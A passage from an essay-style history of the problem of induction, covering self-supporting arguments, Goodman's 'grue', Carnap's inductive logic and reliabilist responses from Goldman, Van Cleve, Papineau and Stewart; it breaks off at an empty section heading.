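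Strawson's comparison with the law is good, but it doesn't entirely support his view. We can still ask whether a legal system is just or keeps people safe, and every injustice in a thoroughly unjust system could be legal. Salmon made a similar point using Feigl's distinction between two senses of "reasonable". A belief can be reasonable because it follows our accepted standards, or because the method behind it is well suited to finding the truth. Inductive beliefs are reasonable in the first sense, but Hume asked whether they are reasonable in the second. Salmon saw little value in a justification that gave people who use induction only the right to call themselves reasonable.

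Salmon later gave an example of how much depends on the choice of standards. Suppose a die has come up two in one sixth of a large number of throws. By the straight rule, this is evidence that it will come up two in one sixth of throws in the long run. Another rule assigns each of the six sides a frequency of one sixth whatever happens, so it leads to the same conclusion but makes the throws irrelevant to it. By the counterinductive rule, the throws are evidence against that conclusion. People who follow any of these rules could define "evidence" by their own rule, and then truly say that they fit their beliefs to what they call evidence. So we can't choose between the rules by appealing to the meaning of "evidence".

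The American philosopher Laurence BonJour gave an influential version of this objection. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, we want to know of an inductive conclusion whether "there is reason to think that it is likely to be true". Conforming to our usual standards is not enough to show this. Strawson could answer that a hundred white draws *are* a reason to think the next ball is likely to be white, since that is the kind of thing we call a reason. But BonJour can fairly ask whether the draws really support the conclusion, and Strawson's remarks about how we use the word "reason" don't settle that.

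If Strawson were right, the principle of induction would be analytic, and nobody would need a special intuition to know it. But people who deny the principle don't seem to misunderstand the word "reasonable" in the way that someone who says there are male vixens misunderstands "vixen". Someone who says that a hundred white draws are no evidence about the next ball seems instead to have a strange opinion about evidence. Popper denied that any number of successful tests gives us a reason to think a theory is even probably true, and he understood the word "reasonable" as well as his critics did.

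## 1953–1968: Self-supporting arguments, Goodman's riddle and Carnap's inductive intuition

Strawson thought induction as a whole needs no justification. A year later Richard Braithwaite, a Cambridge philosopher of science, argued in *Scientific Explanation* (1953) that experience can justify it, and Max Black soon defended a similar view. Both appealed to the past success of induction, as Hume's bread eater had, so they had to explain why their argument wasn't circular, or why its circularity did no harm.

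According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Braithwaite distinguished two ways an argument can be circular. A premise-circular argument has its conclusion among its premises. For about two thousand years, mathematicians tried to prove Euclid's fifth postulate, which concerns parallel lines, from his other four. Salmon points out that these proofs also assumed something equivalent to the fifth postulate, so they couldn't show that it follows from the other four alone.

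Ramsey's defence of induction was rule-circular instead, since it relied on the rule whose reliability it was meant to show. Written out, the argument from the record of induction is:

1. Most of the inductive predictions that people have checked so far were true.
2. So, probably, most inductive predictions are true.

The rule is to infer from "most observed As have been B" that most As are B. Here the As are inductive predictions, and B means "true". The only premise is that most observed inductive predictions have been true, which even a sceptic can accept. The claim that the rule is reliable appears only in the conclusion, not as a premise.

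*Braithwaite's Inductive Justification of Induction* (1961), a critical discussion, called Braithwaite's attempt the most carefully constructed of its kind so far. Black's version was more cautious. He concluded only that the next use of the rule would probably succeed, and he required that people had already tried it in widely varied conditions. He called such arguments self-supporting.

Black thought self-supporting arguments could add support for an inductive rule. Suppose someone notices that the rule has led to a few true predictions and, being cautious, checks more cases. If the rule had failed in all of them, that would have counted against it, so Black argued that its success in them must count in its favour.

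Suppose people have made a hundred inductive predictions about whether a ball will be white or black, and 90 came true. This record is about 10¹⁶ times as likely if induction succeeds nine times in ten as if it does no better than tossing a coin. So anyone who took both hypotheses seriously should now be almost certain that induction has not just been lucky. But the record is just as likely if induction succeeds nine times in ten up to the hundredth prediction and fails nine times in ten after that, so it can't favour the hypothesis that induction always succeeds nine times in ten over this one. Black's argument can make people more confident about the next prediction only if they already think such a sudden change is improbable.

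### Counterinduction supports itself too

In his 1957 article, Salmon objected that an absurd rule can support itself in the same way. If counterinductivists had bet against each of the hundred inductive predictions, they would have been wrong 90 times. They could then argue:

1. Most counterinductive predictions so far were false.
2. So, probably, the next one will be true.

The premise is true, and the inference follows the counterinductive rule as faithfully as Black's argument follows the inductive one. Suppose most of the balls drawn so far were white. The inductivist predicts another white ball and the counterinductivist a black one. Only one of them can be right about the next ball, but each can cite the same hundred predictions as a reason to trust their own rule, and the counterinductivist would treat another hundred failures as further support.

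Salmon concluded that we can't use self-supporting arguments to choose a rule. The 90 successes are evidence that induction will succeed next time only if the inductive rule is a good one. Someone who doubts the rule could take the same successes as a sign that it will fail next time. So we can't establish that induction is better than counterinduction by citing its record to someone who has not yet decided what records are evidence for. It doesn't follow that induction is no better, and Salmon didn't think so.

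The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that we may trust the rules we already use until we find a specific reason to doubt them. It adds that we have such a reason to doubt counterinduction, which has mostly led to false conclusions. This is a fair description of how people proceed. But the false conclusions count against counterinduction only if past failures are a sign of future ones, which a counterinductivist denies. The reply therefore depends on the permission to start from our own rules, and counterinduction's record adds nothing for anyone who doesn't already have that permission.

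Counterinduction does have a peculiar defect, since people who judge it by its own rule can trust it only while it is failing. If it had succeeded in 90 of its hundred predictions, a counterinductivist would have to conclude that it would probably fail next time. We can see this defect without relying on induction, but other rivals don't have it. Salmon imagines a crystal gazer who looks into the ball to find out whether crystal gazing works, and sees that it will do very well, while science is in for "a very bad run of luck".

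Black conceded much of this. He claimed only that self-supporting arguments can raise the standing of a rule that already has some, not that they answer someone who doubts all induction. He also assumed that his readers could recognise some correct inductions. Salmon agreed that most readers can, but asked for "the grounds of such recognition". Mill had been in a similar position, since his widest induction needed narrower ones with some strength of their own. Externalists later argued that a rule-circular argument can justify its conclusion if the rule is reliable, whether or not anyone can recognise that it is.

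### Is deduction any better off?

Defenders of circular arguments often reply that deduction is in the same position. Salmon himself gave two deductive examples. Modus ponens lets us infer q from "p" and "if p then q". We can use it to argue that if snow is white then modus ponens is valid, that snow is white, and that modus ponens is therefore valid. Affirming the consequent is the fallacy of inferring p from "q" and "if p then q". We can use it to argue that if affirming the consequent is valid then coal is black, that coal is black, and that affirming the consequent is therefore valid. Both arguments have true premises and follow the rule they defend, but neither gives anyone a reason to trust that rule.

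In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a story about how little one can do for someone who won't use a rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it in terms of modus ponens. A tortoise accepts "p" and "if p then q" but refuses to accept q. Achilles persuades the tortoise to accept a further premise, that if p is true and p implies q, then q is true. The tortoise still refuses to accept q, and adding more premises of the same sort doesn't help.

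The story supports Braithwaite and Black in distinguishing rule-circularity from premise-circularity. If every inference needed its own rule as a premise, we would need another rule to apply that premise, and so on, and nobody could infer anything. So a rule isn't just an unstated premise. But the story also shows that no argument for modus ponens could convince someone who refuses to use it. In 1976 the philosopher Susan Haack turned this into a dilemma like Hume's, which Huber discusses. A deductive justification of deduction would be circular, while an inductive one would be too weak, because it would show only that deduction usually leads from truths to truths.

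So deduction is no better off if we want an argument that doesn't rely on the rule it defends. Salmon thought we could still take deduction for granted when justifying induction, because a consistent logic can't lead from true premises to a false conclusion. We would have to use deduction to prove this, but we can hardly conceive that it is false. If p is true and p implies q, there seems to be no way for q to be false, whereas anyone can imagine drawing a black ball after a hundred white ones.

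The black ball, though, like the poisonous loaf, is no objection to a claim about probability, so the lack of a non-circular argument is not a special problem for induction. If we may accept modus ponens because we can see that it is valid, we might accept the principle of induction for the same reason. But the principle of induction turned out to be much harder to state than modus ponens, which takes one line and has no obvious exceptions.

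### Goodman's "grue"

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to show that the usual statement of the principle is wrong. The definition uses some future time t, such as the beginning of 2030. A thing is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before t, or if it is blue and nobody does. Nothing has to change colour to be grue. An emerald examined last year is grue because it is green, and a sapphire that nobody digs up until 2031 is grue because it is blue.

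Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined is green. They have all been examined before 2030, so every one of them is also grue. The rule of expecting more of what we have observed without exception now gives two predictions about the first new emerald that someone examines in 2030:

1. All observed emeralds have been green, so this one will probably be green.
2. All observed emeralds have been grue, so this one will probably be grue.

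Nobody will have examined this emerald before 2030, so it can be grue only if it is blue. The same rule, applied to the same stones, therefore leads to incompatible predictions, that the emerald is green and that it is blue. So the principle of induction can't hold for every property B. Russell had reached the same conclusion by considering the class of white things other than the next swan.

Goodman argued that whether a word has a date hidden in it depends on the language we start with, so we can't dismiss "grue" as artificial on that ground and use the rule only with ordinary words like "green". Suppose "bleen" applies to things examined before t that are blue, and to things not examined before t that are green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention a date to define "green", since it applies to grue things examined before t and to bleen things not examined before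 t.

The two words do seem to differ, because we can see that a stone is green without knowing what year it is. But it isn't obvious why being easy to see should make a property more likely to continue. Anyone who says it does has added something to the principle of induction, and we could ask for a reason to believe the addition.

Goodman's riddle does more damage to the uniformity principle. If all the emeralds that people dig up after 2030 are blue, nature will still have been uniform in one respect, since every emerald will be grue. The claim that nature is uniform is therefore uninformative unless it specifies the respects in which nature is uniform. Mill had said that the only difficulty was to find the right description, and Goodman showed that this difficulty is most of the problem.

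Grue is also a harder case for Black than counterinduction, whose terrible record gives most people a reason to dismiss it. Anyone who predicted that the next emerald would be grue would have been right every time so far, as would anyone who predicted that it would be green. The two methods have the same record until 2030, so no experience before then can favor one over the other. As with Builes's two books, anyone who expects a green emerald in 2030 must get that preference from their prior probabilities.

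### Justification by mutual adjustment

Goodman thought we could justify induction in the same way we justify deduction. We justify a deductive inference by showing that it conforms to a general rule, and he thought we justify the rule by showing that it fits the inferences we accept. When a rule and an inference conflict, we change whichever we are more willing to give up. Huber quotes Goodman's admission that this looks "flagrantly circular" and his reply that the circle is virtuous, because "in the agreement achieved lies the only justification needed for either".

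For example, a gambler who has seen black come up ten times in a row at roulette may feel sure that red is due, yet also accept that earlier spins have no influence on later ones. Most people who notice this conflict give up the inference to red and keep the rule. In the case of grue, hardly anyone is willing to predict blue emeralds in 2030, so we instead have to change the inductive rule by restricting it to certain properties.

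Goodman proposed restricting induction to properties whose names are "entrenched", roughly meaning that people have often used them in past inductions. "Green" has a long history of such use and "grue" has none. *Induction*, an encyclopedia article, calls this proposal "less than satisfying", and Huber objects that it derives what we ought to infer from what we do infer. If our ancestors had talked about grue emeralds instead of green ones, Goodman's rule would favour the prediction that emeralds will be blue in 2030. It is hard to believe that the evidence about an unexamined emerald depends on how people used to talk.

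Huber also thinks the method fails for deduction. "Athens is the capital of Greece" entails that either Athens is the capital of Greece or the moon is made of cheese. Many people would refuse to draw this conclusion, yet few logicians have wanted to change the rule that permits it. Instead, philosophers such as Paul Grice have developed theories to explain why we find such inferences odd. Huber concludes that the agreement between accepted inferences and valid rules is a fiction.

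This seems hasty. Grice's explanation was that we expect people to be informative and relevant, and someone who brings up the moon is neither. A person who accepts this explanation may well stop thinking that the conclusion doesn't follow, which is the kind of adjustment Goodman had in mind.

A more serious problem is that rules and inferences may be too easy to bring into agreement. Counterinductivists achieve this if their rules fit all the inferences they accept, and so do gamblers who give up their belief that the wheel has no memory. Goodman improved on Strawson by explaining how people can correct their own standards, but the process begins with inferences that people happen to find acceptable. Making these judgments agree may increase any credibility they already have, as Mill's inductions were meant to support one another, but it adds nothing if they have none.

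### Carnap's formula

Rudolf Carnap, a German-born philosopher and former leading member of the Vienna Circle of logical empiricists, came to give such judgments a larger role. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, he spent most of his time from 1942 until his death in 1970 on a logic of induction. Like Keynes, he thought that logic fixes the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. But he wanted to calculate this degree from explicit axioms, where Keynes had relied on perceiving it.

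Four draws from an urn of white and black balls illustrate the choice Carnap faced. Suppose we treat all 16 possible sequences of colours as equally likely, and the first three balls are white. Two sequences remain, one ending in white and the other in black, and they are still equally likely. So the probability that the fourth ball is white is 1/2, just as it was before the first draw. The same would be true after three hundred white balls, so on this assignment we could never learn from experience.

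In 1950 Carnap suggested treating each *number* of white balls as equally likely instead. There are five possible numbers, from none to four, so each gets 1/5. We then divide each fifth equally among the sequences with that number of white balls. Only one sequence has four white balls, so it gets the whole 1/5. Four sequences have exactly three, so each of these gets 1/20. After three white balls, the probability that the fourth is white is then

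(1/5) / (1/5 + 1/20) = 4/5

Both assignments satisfy Carnap's symmetry condition, that probabilities don't depend on which particular balls have which colour. Both also look impartial, since each treats all the members of some set of possibilities alike. Yet only one of them lets us learn from experience. Carnap suggested that his assignment could replace the old principle of the uniformity of nature with a requirement of logic. But he still needed a reason to be impartial about numbers of white balls rather than about sequences.

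Two years later he described a whole family of methods. In the form the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, the probability that the next ball has colour i is

(N_i + k) / (N + kt)

Here N is the number of draws so far, N_i is the number that had colour i, t is the number of possible colours, and k is any positive number. The Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson had earlier derived the formula for three or more colours from the assumption that the probability of colour i depends only on N and N_i.

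Suppose there are two colours, and nine of the first ten balls are white. If k = 1, the probability that the next ball is white is

(9 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 10/12, or about 0.83

If k = 10, it is

(9 + 10) / (10 + 20) = 19/30, or about 0.63

Choosing k is like pretending to have already drawn k balls of each colour. As k approaches zero, the result approaches 0.9, the value the straight rule gives. If k is a thousand, the result is just over 0.5, so the ten draws have made almost no difference. After 900 white balls in a thousand draws, k = 1 and k = 10 both give about 0.9. Two people who choose different values will therefore eventually agree, but after ten draws they may disagree about whether to take a bet, and they can't use those draws to settle whose k is better.

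In 1952 Carnap advised choosing an inductive method for its usefulness. He wrote that a person dissatisfied with a method can change it "just as he changes a saw or an automobile". He recognised that no method does best in every possible world. For example, if the urn is 90% white, k = 1 will soon give estimates closer to the truth than k = 10 will, but if it is half white and the first ten draws were a fluke, k = 10 will be closer. The trouble with the comparison is that people sell an unreliable car because they expect it to keep breaking down. To give up an inductive method because it has done badly, they must already have some way of learning from its record. Carnap later preferred a more principled way of choosing.

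Carnap also had to choose a language. If ten examined emeralds were all green, then with two possible colours and k = 1 the probability that the next one is green is 11/12. But applying the same formula to "grue" and "bleen" gives a probability of 11/12 that the next one is grue, which for an emerald first examined in 2030 means blue. Carnap thought we should prefer properties like green, which involve no reference to a time or place, and he agreed that the choice of language was an important problem in its own right.

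### Inductive intuition

Carnap divided the problem of justifying induction into two parts. The first is to give reasons for accepting the axioms of inductive logic, and the second is to give reasons for choosing one of the many methods the axioms allow. Huber traces Carnap's answer to the first part through Carnap's 1963 replies to critics and a 1968 paper.

In 1963 Carnap wrote that the reasons for accepting the axioms "are based upon our intuitive judgments concerning inductive validity". One of his examples was the mathematician John Kemeny's condition that people who bet according to their degrees of confirmation should never be committed to a set of bets on which they might lose but couldn't win. Carnap found this condition intuitively valid and accepted the laws of probability as axioms because of it. He inferred that nobody can give a purely deductive justification of induction, and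 that the reasons for accepting the axioms are a priori.

Carnap defended this view at a colloquium in London in 1965, and published the paper as *Inductive Logic and Inductive Intuition* (1968). In it he called the source of these judgments inductive intuition, and compared it to the intuition we rely on in deductive logic. He expected people to object that he was using inductive reasoning to defend inductive reasoning, and admitted that this looked like a vicious circle. He answered that whenever we try to clarify what we mean, we explain one thing by another and then explain the second by the first. He called someone who couldn't tell good inductive steps from bad ones even in the simplest cases "inductively blind", and thought there was no hope of convincing such a person of anything in inductive logic.

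Mario Bunge, John Watkins, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, Popper and Jaakko Hintikka all contributed to the published discussion. Popper and Hintikka had written elsewhere about the problem that universal laws can keep a probability of zero, which also affects Carnap's system. Popper raised it in the 1930s, and Hintikka proposed a way to avoid it in 1966. Carnap responded that we can measure a law's support by the probability that it will hold in the next case. A probability of zero is a real problem for anyone who wants to say that physicists have good evidence for universal laws, but it doesn't undermine the claim that the next ball will probably be white.

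Carnap's remark about blindness is a good answer to the complaint about circularity, because no theory of reasoning can persuade someone who accepts no reasoning at all. Carroll's tortoise is no threat to logic for the same reason. But colour-blind people can discover that they are missing something, because they can watch other people sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones by colour and then check the results by tasting. If a counterinductivist said that Carnap was the blind one, Carnap could offer no further test that didn't depend on inductive judgments.

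Almost everyone who considers the first assignment, on which three hundred white balls leave the probability of another at 1/2, thinks something has gone wrong. This reaction gives some support to the principle of induction, which requires only that a long run of white balls makes another one probable. But hardly anyone has an intuition that after nine white balls in ten the probability of another is 0.83 rather than 0.63. Intuition seems to help with the first part of Carnap's problem but to leave much of the second open. Ramsey's complaint against Keynes had a similar result.

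### Did Carnap admit the synthetic a priori?

In the 1930s and 1940s Carnap had denied that anyone can know synthetic truths a priori. Huber argues that his later account of induction commits him to a multitude of them. The argument goes like this:

1. Carnap held that the axioms of inductive logic are analytic, but that we accept them for reasons such as the condition about fair bets.
2. He held that these reasons are a priori.
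3. He also held that nobody can give a purely deductive justification of induction.
4. On his own definitions, analytic truths are those that follow from the rules of a logical system or hold in all its models. If the reasons were analytic in this sense, they would provide a purely deductive justification.
5. So the reasons are synthetic, and we know them a priori.

Carnap doesn't seem to have noticed this. In the 1968 paper he listed the kinds of consideration philosophers have used in arguments about rationality. The last was general synthetic principles such as the uniformity of the world. He passed over these because, he said, most philosophers now rejected them, though he mentioned that Russell still relied on one.

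Huber thinks Carnap went wrong by treating the conditions as commands that bind people whatever they want, instead of as means to an end. We can discover what serves an end by proof or observation, and Huber says that postulating a faculty of intuition instead is "just giving up and not admitting it". But Huber's own approach, which builds on Reichenbach's proof, doesn't give us a reason to think the next ball is white either.

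Carnap might have escaped the charge by denying that his conditions are truths at all. He distinguished questions we can answer within a language from the question of which language to adopt, and regarded the choice of language as a practical matter. The philosopher Arthur Burks suggested applying this distinction to induction, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap found the suggestion "illuminating". On this view, the condition about fair bets is a proposal about how to use the phrase "degree of confirmation". A proposal is neither true nor false, so accepting one doesn't require synthetic knowledge.

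But this escape has a worse consequence than the admission it avoids. Carnap wrote that "questions of rationality are purely a priori", which suggests he thought they had right answers. If they do, and we can know some of them by intuition, he had come close to Russell's view of 1912. If there are only proposals, people who adopt axioms on which a hundred white balls make a black one more likely have not made a mistake about the evidence, but have only chosen to use the phrase "degree of confirmation" differently.

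## 1979–2026: Induction as a reliable process

Carnap thought people need to be able to tell good inductive steps from bad ones, but reliabilists think people can have justified expectations without this ability. On their view, we are justified in expecting the next loaf to nourish us if the kind of reasoning behind this expectation usually leads to true beliefs, whether or not anyone can show that it does. Ramsey had judged induction in much the same way in 1926, and Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) turned the idea into a general theory of justification. In *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, Beddor (2026) still counts it among the leading theories.

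### Conditional reliability

Goldman wanted to explain what makes beliefs justified without using terms like "good grounds" or "probable" in the sense of "supported by evidence". He therefore couldn't start from the principle of induction, which uses such terms. He also rejected the idea that a belief is justified if nobody can understand it without believing it. He didn't think an irrepressible tendency to believe that some events have causes would make every such belief justified. The same objection applies to Reid's inductive principle.

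Goldman looked instead at what causes beliefs. He argued that perception, memory and good reasoning produce justified beliefs because they usually lead to true ones, while beliefs from guesswork, wishful thinking and hasty generalisation are unjustified because they are often false. Likewise, an induction from a varied sample justifies its conclusion better than one from a narrow sample, because narrow samples lead to more mistakes.

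Reasoning needs a special standard, since it starts from other beliefs. Someone who misremembers the colours of the balls they drew may reason well and still make a false prediction. Goldman called a process conditionally reliable if a sufficient proportion of the beliefs it produces are true, given that the beliefs it starts from are true. Suppose people make 1,000 inductive inferences, 200 of them from false premises. If 720 of the other 800 lead to true conclusions, the conditional reliability of their reasoning is

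720/800 = 0.9

however badly the 200 turned out. Goldman didn't say what proportion was sufficient, because he thought our ordinary idea of justification was vague about this. But it can be less than 100%, so a justified belief can be false.

On this theory, a belief we reach by reasoning is justified if the reasoning is conditionally reliable and the beliefs it started from are justified. Those beliefs may come from earlier reasoning, but ultimately they come from processes such as perception, which don't start from beliefs and so must be unconditionally reliable.

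The believer doesn't have to know any of this. Goldman thought that people who have forgotten their evidence for a belief can still be justified in holding it, and that animals and young children have justified beliefs without any views about where those beliefs come from. If induction is reliable, even Russell's chicken may have been justified in expecting to be fed on the day the man wrung its neck.

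### Van Cleve's argument from the record

In 1984 the American philosopher James Van Cleve used this view of justification to defend the argument from the past success of induction. Applied to bread, his defence goes like this:

1. A child remembers that many loaves have been nourishing and infers that the next one will be too. If induction is conditionally reliable, this expectation is justified, because the child's memories are.
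2. The child eats the next loaf and finds that the expectation was true. Over the years, the child makes many such predictions and observes that most of them come true.
3. The child, now an adult, infers by induction that most inductive predictions are true.
4. The adult's premise, that most of the observed predictions came true, is justified by observation and memory. So if induction is conditionally reliable, the belief that it is reliable is justified too.

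The argument in the third step is rule-circular, but its conclusion isn't among its premises. For the child's expectation about bread to be justified, induction only had to be reliable; the child didn't have to believe that it was. The adult didn't need to believe it either before concluding it. Sosna (2021), in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification*, describes this as the difference between satisfying a principle about justification and establishing that one satisfies it.

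Mill's defence of uniformity relied on the first inductions having some strength of their own, but he couldn't explain where that strength came from. Van Cleve says it comes from the reliability of induction. He can also explain what is wrong with the counterinductivist's argument, which has the same form as the inductivist's and a true premise. If counterinduction is unreliable, the argument doesn't justify its conclusion. Black couldn't give this explanation, because he relied on his readers to recognise which inferences were correct.

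Van Cleve rejects two steps in Hume's argument. He holds that an expectation, such as the child's first one, can be justified even if no argument supports what it presupposes. He also holds that an argument can sometimes support what it presupposes, so the adult can learn from the record.

### Who is the argument for?

The British philosopher David Papineau defended a similar argument, about knowledge rather than justification, in *Reliabilism, Induction, and Scepticism* (1993), a chapter reworked from a 1992 article. He thought we value knowledge because we want to avoid error, and that a process can help us avoid error without being infallible. If a method of forecasting rain is right 95% of the time, we should be 95% confident in its forecasts and stake up to £19 to win £1. So the possibility that an inductive conclusion is false is no reason to deny that we know it.

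Some reliabilists would stop there, because people can know things without knowing that they know them. Papineau accepted this for ordinary people, but he thought a philosopher who claims that induction gives us knowledge because it is reliable should be able to say why they think it is reliable. He pointed to past inductions whose conclusions had turned out true and inferred that inductions generally lead to truths.

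Papineau didn't expect this argument to persuade counterinductivists or people who had given up induction. He wrote that it was "not supposed to do very much". It was for people who already use induction, have no reason to distrust it, and want to know whether it is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the argument as a consistency check on their beliefs.

Induction could have failed such a check, so the check is worth something. But Papineau accepts the objection Salmon had made to Black, that passing it gives no reason to trust induction if someone hasn't yet decided what records are evidence for.

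### A fact nobody can check independently

On this view, if induction is reliable, we are justified in expecting bread to nourish us and in believing that induction is reliable. But we can't find out whether it is reliable without using induction. Reliabilists can therefore seem to have shown only that induction would be justified if the world were suited to it, which Hume could have accepted.

Reliabilists answer that people can satisfy a condition without first checking that they do. A barometer can be accurate before anyone has tested it. If induction is in fact reliable, our expectation about bread is justified, and we need to establish that reliability only if we want to prove that the expectation is justified. They add that induction is no worse off than our other basic sources of belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes the American philosopher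 William Alston's argument that we can't show perception, memory or reasoning to be reliable without relying on them. If I doubt my eyesight, I can ask a friend what is on the table, but then I have to trust my hearing.

This is a good reason not to demand an independent check for everything, but it doesn't show that induction is reliable. It also raises a worry about how easily reliabilists can reach that conclusion. In an example from Sosna, someone wonders whether their perception is reliable. They look at the desk, believe they see a mug, and conclude that their perception is working. They do the same with a clock on the wall, and after enough of these tests they decide that their perception is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. It is a poor test because it checks perception only against itself, so perception could never fail.

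Van Cleve's record of predictions is better evidence than bootstrapping provides, because the predictions can fail. Someone predicts a white ball from earlier draws and then looks at the next ball, which may be black. Papineau's version is closer to bootstrapping, because the past successes he cites are general conclusions, such as that all ravens are black. Nobody has seen every raven, so we need induction to decide that this conclusion is true. Papineau replied that if induction can justify his argument's conclusion, it can also justify the premises. That is consistent, but it means the premises are much weaker evidence than a list of predictions that people have checked by looking.

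Neither version helps with the possibility that induction has been reliable only until now. Goldman left open whether a process's reliability is the proportion of true beliefs it actually produces in the long run or the proportion it would produce in realistic circumstances. If it is the actual proportion, what happens after today can determine whether today's expectation about bread is justified. Ramsey's view of induction as a good habit had the same difficulty.

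Goldman discussed a closely related case in which a benevolent demon arranges things so that people's wishes usually come true. Wishful thinking would then be reliable, but many people wouldn't want to say that it leads to justified beliefs. One of Goldman's suggestions was to judge beliefs in imaginary worlds by whether the process that produces them is reliable in our own. By that standard, the people in Builes's irregular world have justified expectations, because they reason in a way that is reliable in our world, even though many of those expectations are about to turn out false.

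But our own world might be the irregular one. Goldman considered this too, imagining that a demon who had been inactive until now was about to start granting our wishes. Wishful thinking would then turn out to be reliable in our world. He responded that his real aim was to explain why we *count* some beliefs as justified, and that this depends on which processes we believe to be reliable. This explains why we would call today's expectation about bread justified even if nature became irregular tomorrow. But Strawson could have given much the same explanation, and it doesn't tell us whether we are right to call the expectation justified.

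### Reasons the believer doesn't have

Internalists object that reliability isn't enough, since even if palm reading happened to work, the prediction about Fred's death would still seem unjustified.

Goldman partly agreed. He imagined that Jones's parents, whom Jones has excellent reason to trust, tell him that most of his memories from the age of seven are mistaken. Jones ignores them and goes on believing these memories, which are accurate. Goldman thought Jones's beliefs were unjustified, because Jones would have given them up if he had used his evidence properly. He therefore added the condition that, roughly, a reliable process doesn't justify a belief if another reliable process available to the person, such as thinking about what they had been told, would have led them to drop it. Most palm readers have met plenty of evidence against palmistry, so this condition excludes them too.

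It doesn't exclude people who use induction after reading Hume. Reliabilists think that only evidence against a method takes justification away, and Hume's argument isn't evidence that the uniformity principle is false or that induction usually leads to error. His readers at most lack an argument for induction, whereas Jones has evidence against his memories.

An internalist wants more than this. *Some Questions About the Problem of the Problem of Induction* (2015) discusses a principle from the philosopher Roger White. By this principle, if someone considers whether the method that led them to a conclusion is reliable, and they aren't justified in believing that it is, they aren't justified in believing the conclusion either. Children and animals never consider the question, so the principle allows their beliefs to be justified.

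Externalists can deny White's principle, but they may not need to do so to defend Van Cleve's argument. Suppose a baker wonders whether induction is reliable, looks at its record and concludes, by induction, that it is. Applied to this conclusion, White's principle implies only that if the baker isn't justified in believing that induction is reliable, then the baker isn't justified in believing that induction is reliable. This is trivially true, so it can't show that the argument fails. An internalist who wants to rule out the argument has to require that the baker be justified in trusting induction *before* using it to study the record. But if everyone had to meet this requirement for every basic method, nobody could begin to form justified beliefs.

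Papineau thought the demand for an argument that would persuade any intelligent being came from the mistaken idea that knowledge requires certainty. That seems hasty, because Keynes and Carnap didn't want certainty but did want people to be able to recognise that a hundred white draws make another white ball probable. The internalist can grant that a child doesn't need a reason to trust induction and still ask whether there is one. If the reliabilist answers that induction is reliable, people who haven't decided whether it is still don't know what to expect from the next ball, because they have only been told what would make their expectation justified.

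### Is induction conditionally reliable?

So far, reliabilists have assumed that induction is conditionally reliable and argued about what follows. Goodman's "grue" is a problem for that assumption. Papineau conceded that, because of such words, simply extending observed patterns is "downright unreliable". Stewart (2026), in *Conditional reliability and induction*, argues that this threatens the standard reliabilist account of inference. If inductive inferences are conditionally unreliable, they can't justify any belief, and reliabilists would have to become sceptics about induction.

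To see why, suppose there are ten colours. For each one, define a property that an emerald has if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody does and it has the chosen colour. If the chosen colour is green, the property is simply being green; if it is blue, the property is grue. All the emeralds that people have examined so far have all ten properties. The rule of expecting more of what we have always observed therefore allows ten predictions about the first new emerald that someone examines in 2030, each giving it a different colour. All ten inferences start from true premises, but at most one can have a true conclusion, even if the emerald is green. With more colours, the rule would be right even less often.

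We might reply that nobody makes the other nine inferences. Goldman spoke of the beliefs that a process produces, and people hardly ever form beliefs about grue emeralds. But whether this reply works depends on how we describe the process, which Goldman admitted he couldn't settle. A process described narrowly enough happens only once, so it is either completely reliable or completely unreliable. To avoid such results, he suggested that the relevant processes should accept beliefs about anything. This rule also excludes the process of believing whatever the Pope says, which would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible, though Goldman didn't think this would make the resulting beliefs justified. But a process of extending patterns that accepts beliefs about anything also accepts beliefs about grue, and restricting it to green and similar properties breaks Goldman's rule.

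Papineau's solution was that scientists start with a limited range of possible explanations and eliminate all but one, rather than simply extending patterns. For example, if only a virus could cause an infectious disease that antibiotics don't cure, a few observations may be enough to show that chickenpox comes from a herpes virus. Such inferences are reliable if the true explanation is in the range that scientists consider. But to show that they are reliable, we have to explain how we know that only a virus could be the cause, and this takes another induction from a wider range. Papineau tentatively suggested that this series of inductions ends in basic physics. Physicists consider only theories that are simple in a certain way, so their methods will lead them to conclude that the world is simple in that way, which would explain why the methods work.

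Stewart still holds that reliability matters but revises the analysis to take account of inferential dispositions, the inferences a person is inclined to make. One natural way to do this is to judge a person's inference by how often following their inclinations would lead them to the truth. Most people who see a hundred green emeralds are disposed to expect later ones to be green, not grue. If later emeralds are green, this disposition leads to truths, and it doesn't matter that other inferences of the same logical form would not.

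This is more plausible than Goodman's appeal to entrenched words, because a disposition has to lead to the truth, and not just be common, to justify anything. But it has the same weakness as the rest of reliabilism. Someone who is disposed to expect grue emeralds will have the same record as us until 2030. Which of us is now justified about 2030 depends on what colour the emeralds turn out to be, or at least on facts about emeralds that neither of us can yet detect. If we think the hundred green emeralds already support our prediction better than theirs, we need some other explanation of why.

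### What part does experience play?

The child's expectation about the next loaf depends on experience of earlier loaves. On the reliabilist view, the step from that experience to the expectation needs no support, as long as it is a step of a reliable kind. Reliabilism therefore removes the need for a basis for induction, whether in experience or anywhere else. Experience serves as evidence for induction's reliability only afterwards, when people look at how well induction has worked.

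Their conclusion is a claim about nature, closer to the uniformity principle than to the principle of induction. The principle of induction also applies to someone who hasn't yet formed a belief about the next ball. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* explains, Goldman was mainly concerned with the justification of beliefs that people actually hold, not with whether they have grounds for forming new ones. But he extended his theory to beliefs not yet formed. On the extended theory, it is reasonable for someone to believe that the next ball is white if they could use a reliable process to reach that belief from what they already believe and remember.

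Experience can then support the principle of induction as well, since what is reasonable depends on what is reliable. But this makes the principle contingent. If induction were unreliable, a hundred white draws wouldn't make it reasonable to expect another white ball, however the draws looked to the person who made them. If Keynes was right that induction would remain reasonable even in a universe where it was useless, reliability can't be what makes it reasonable.

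## 1998–2021: The return of a priori justification

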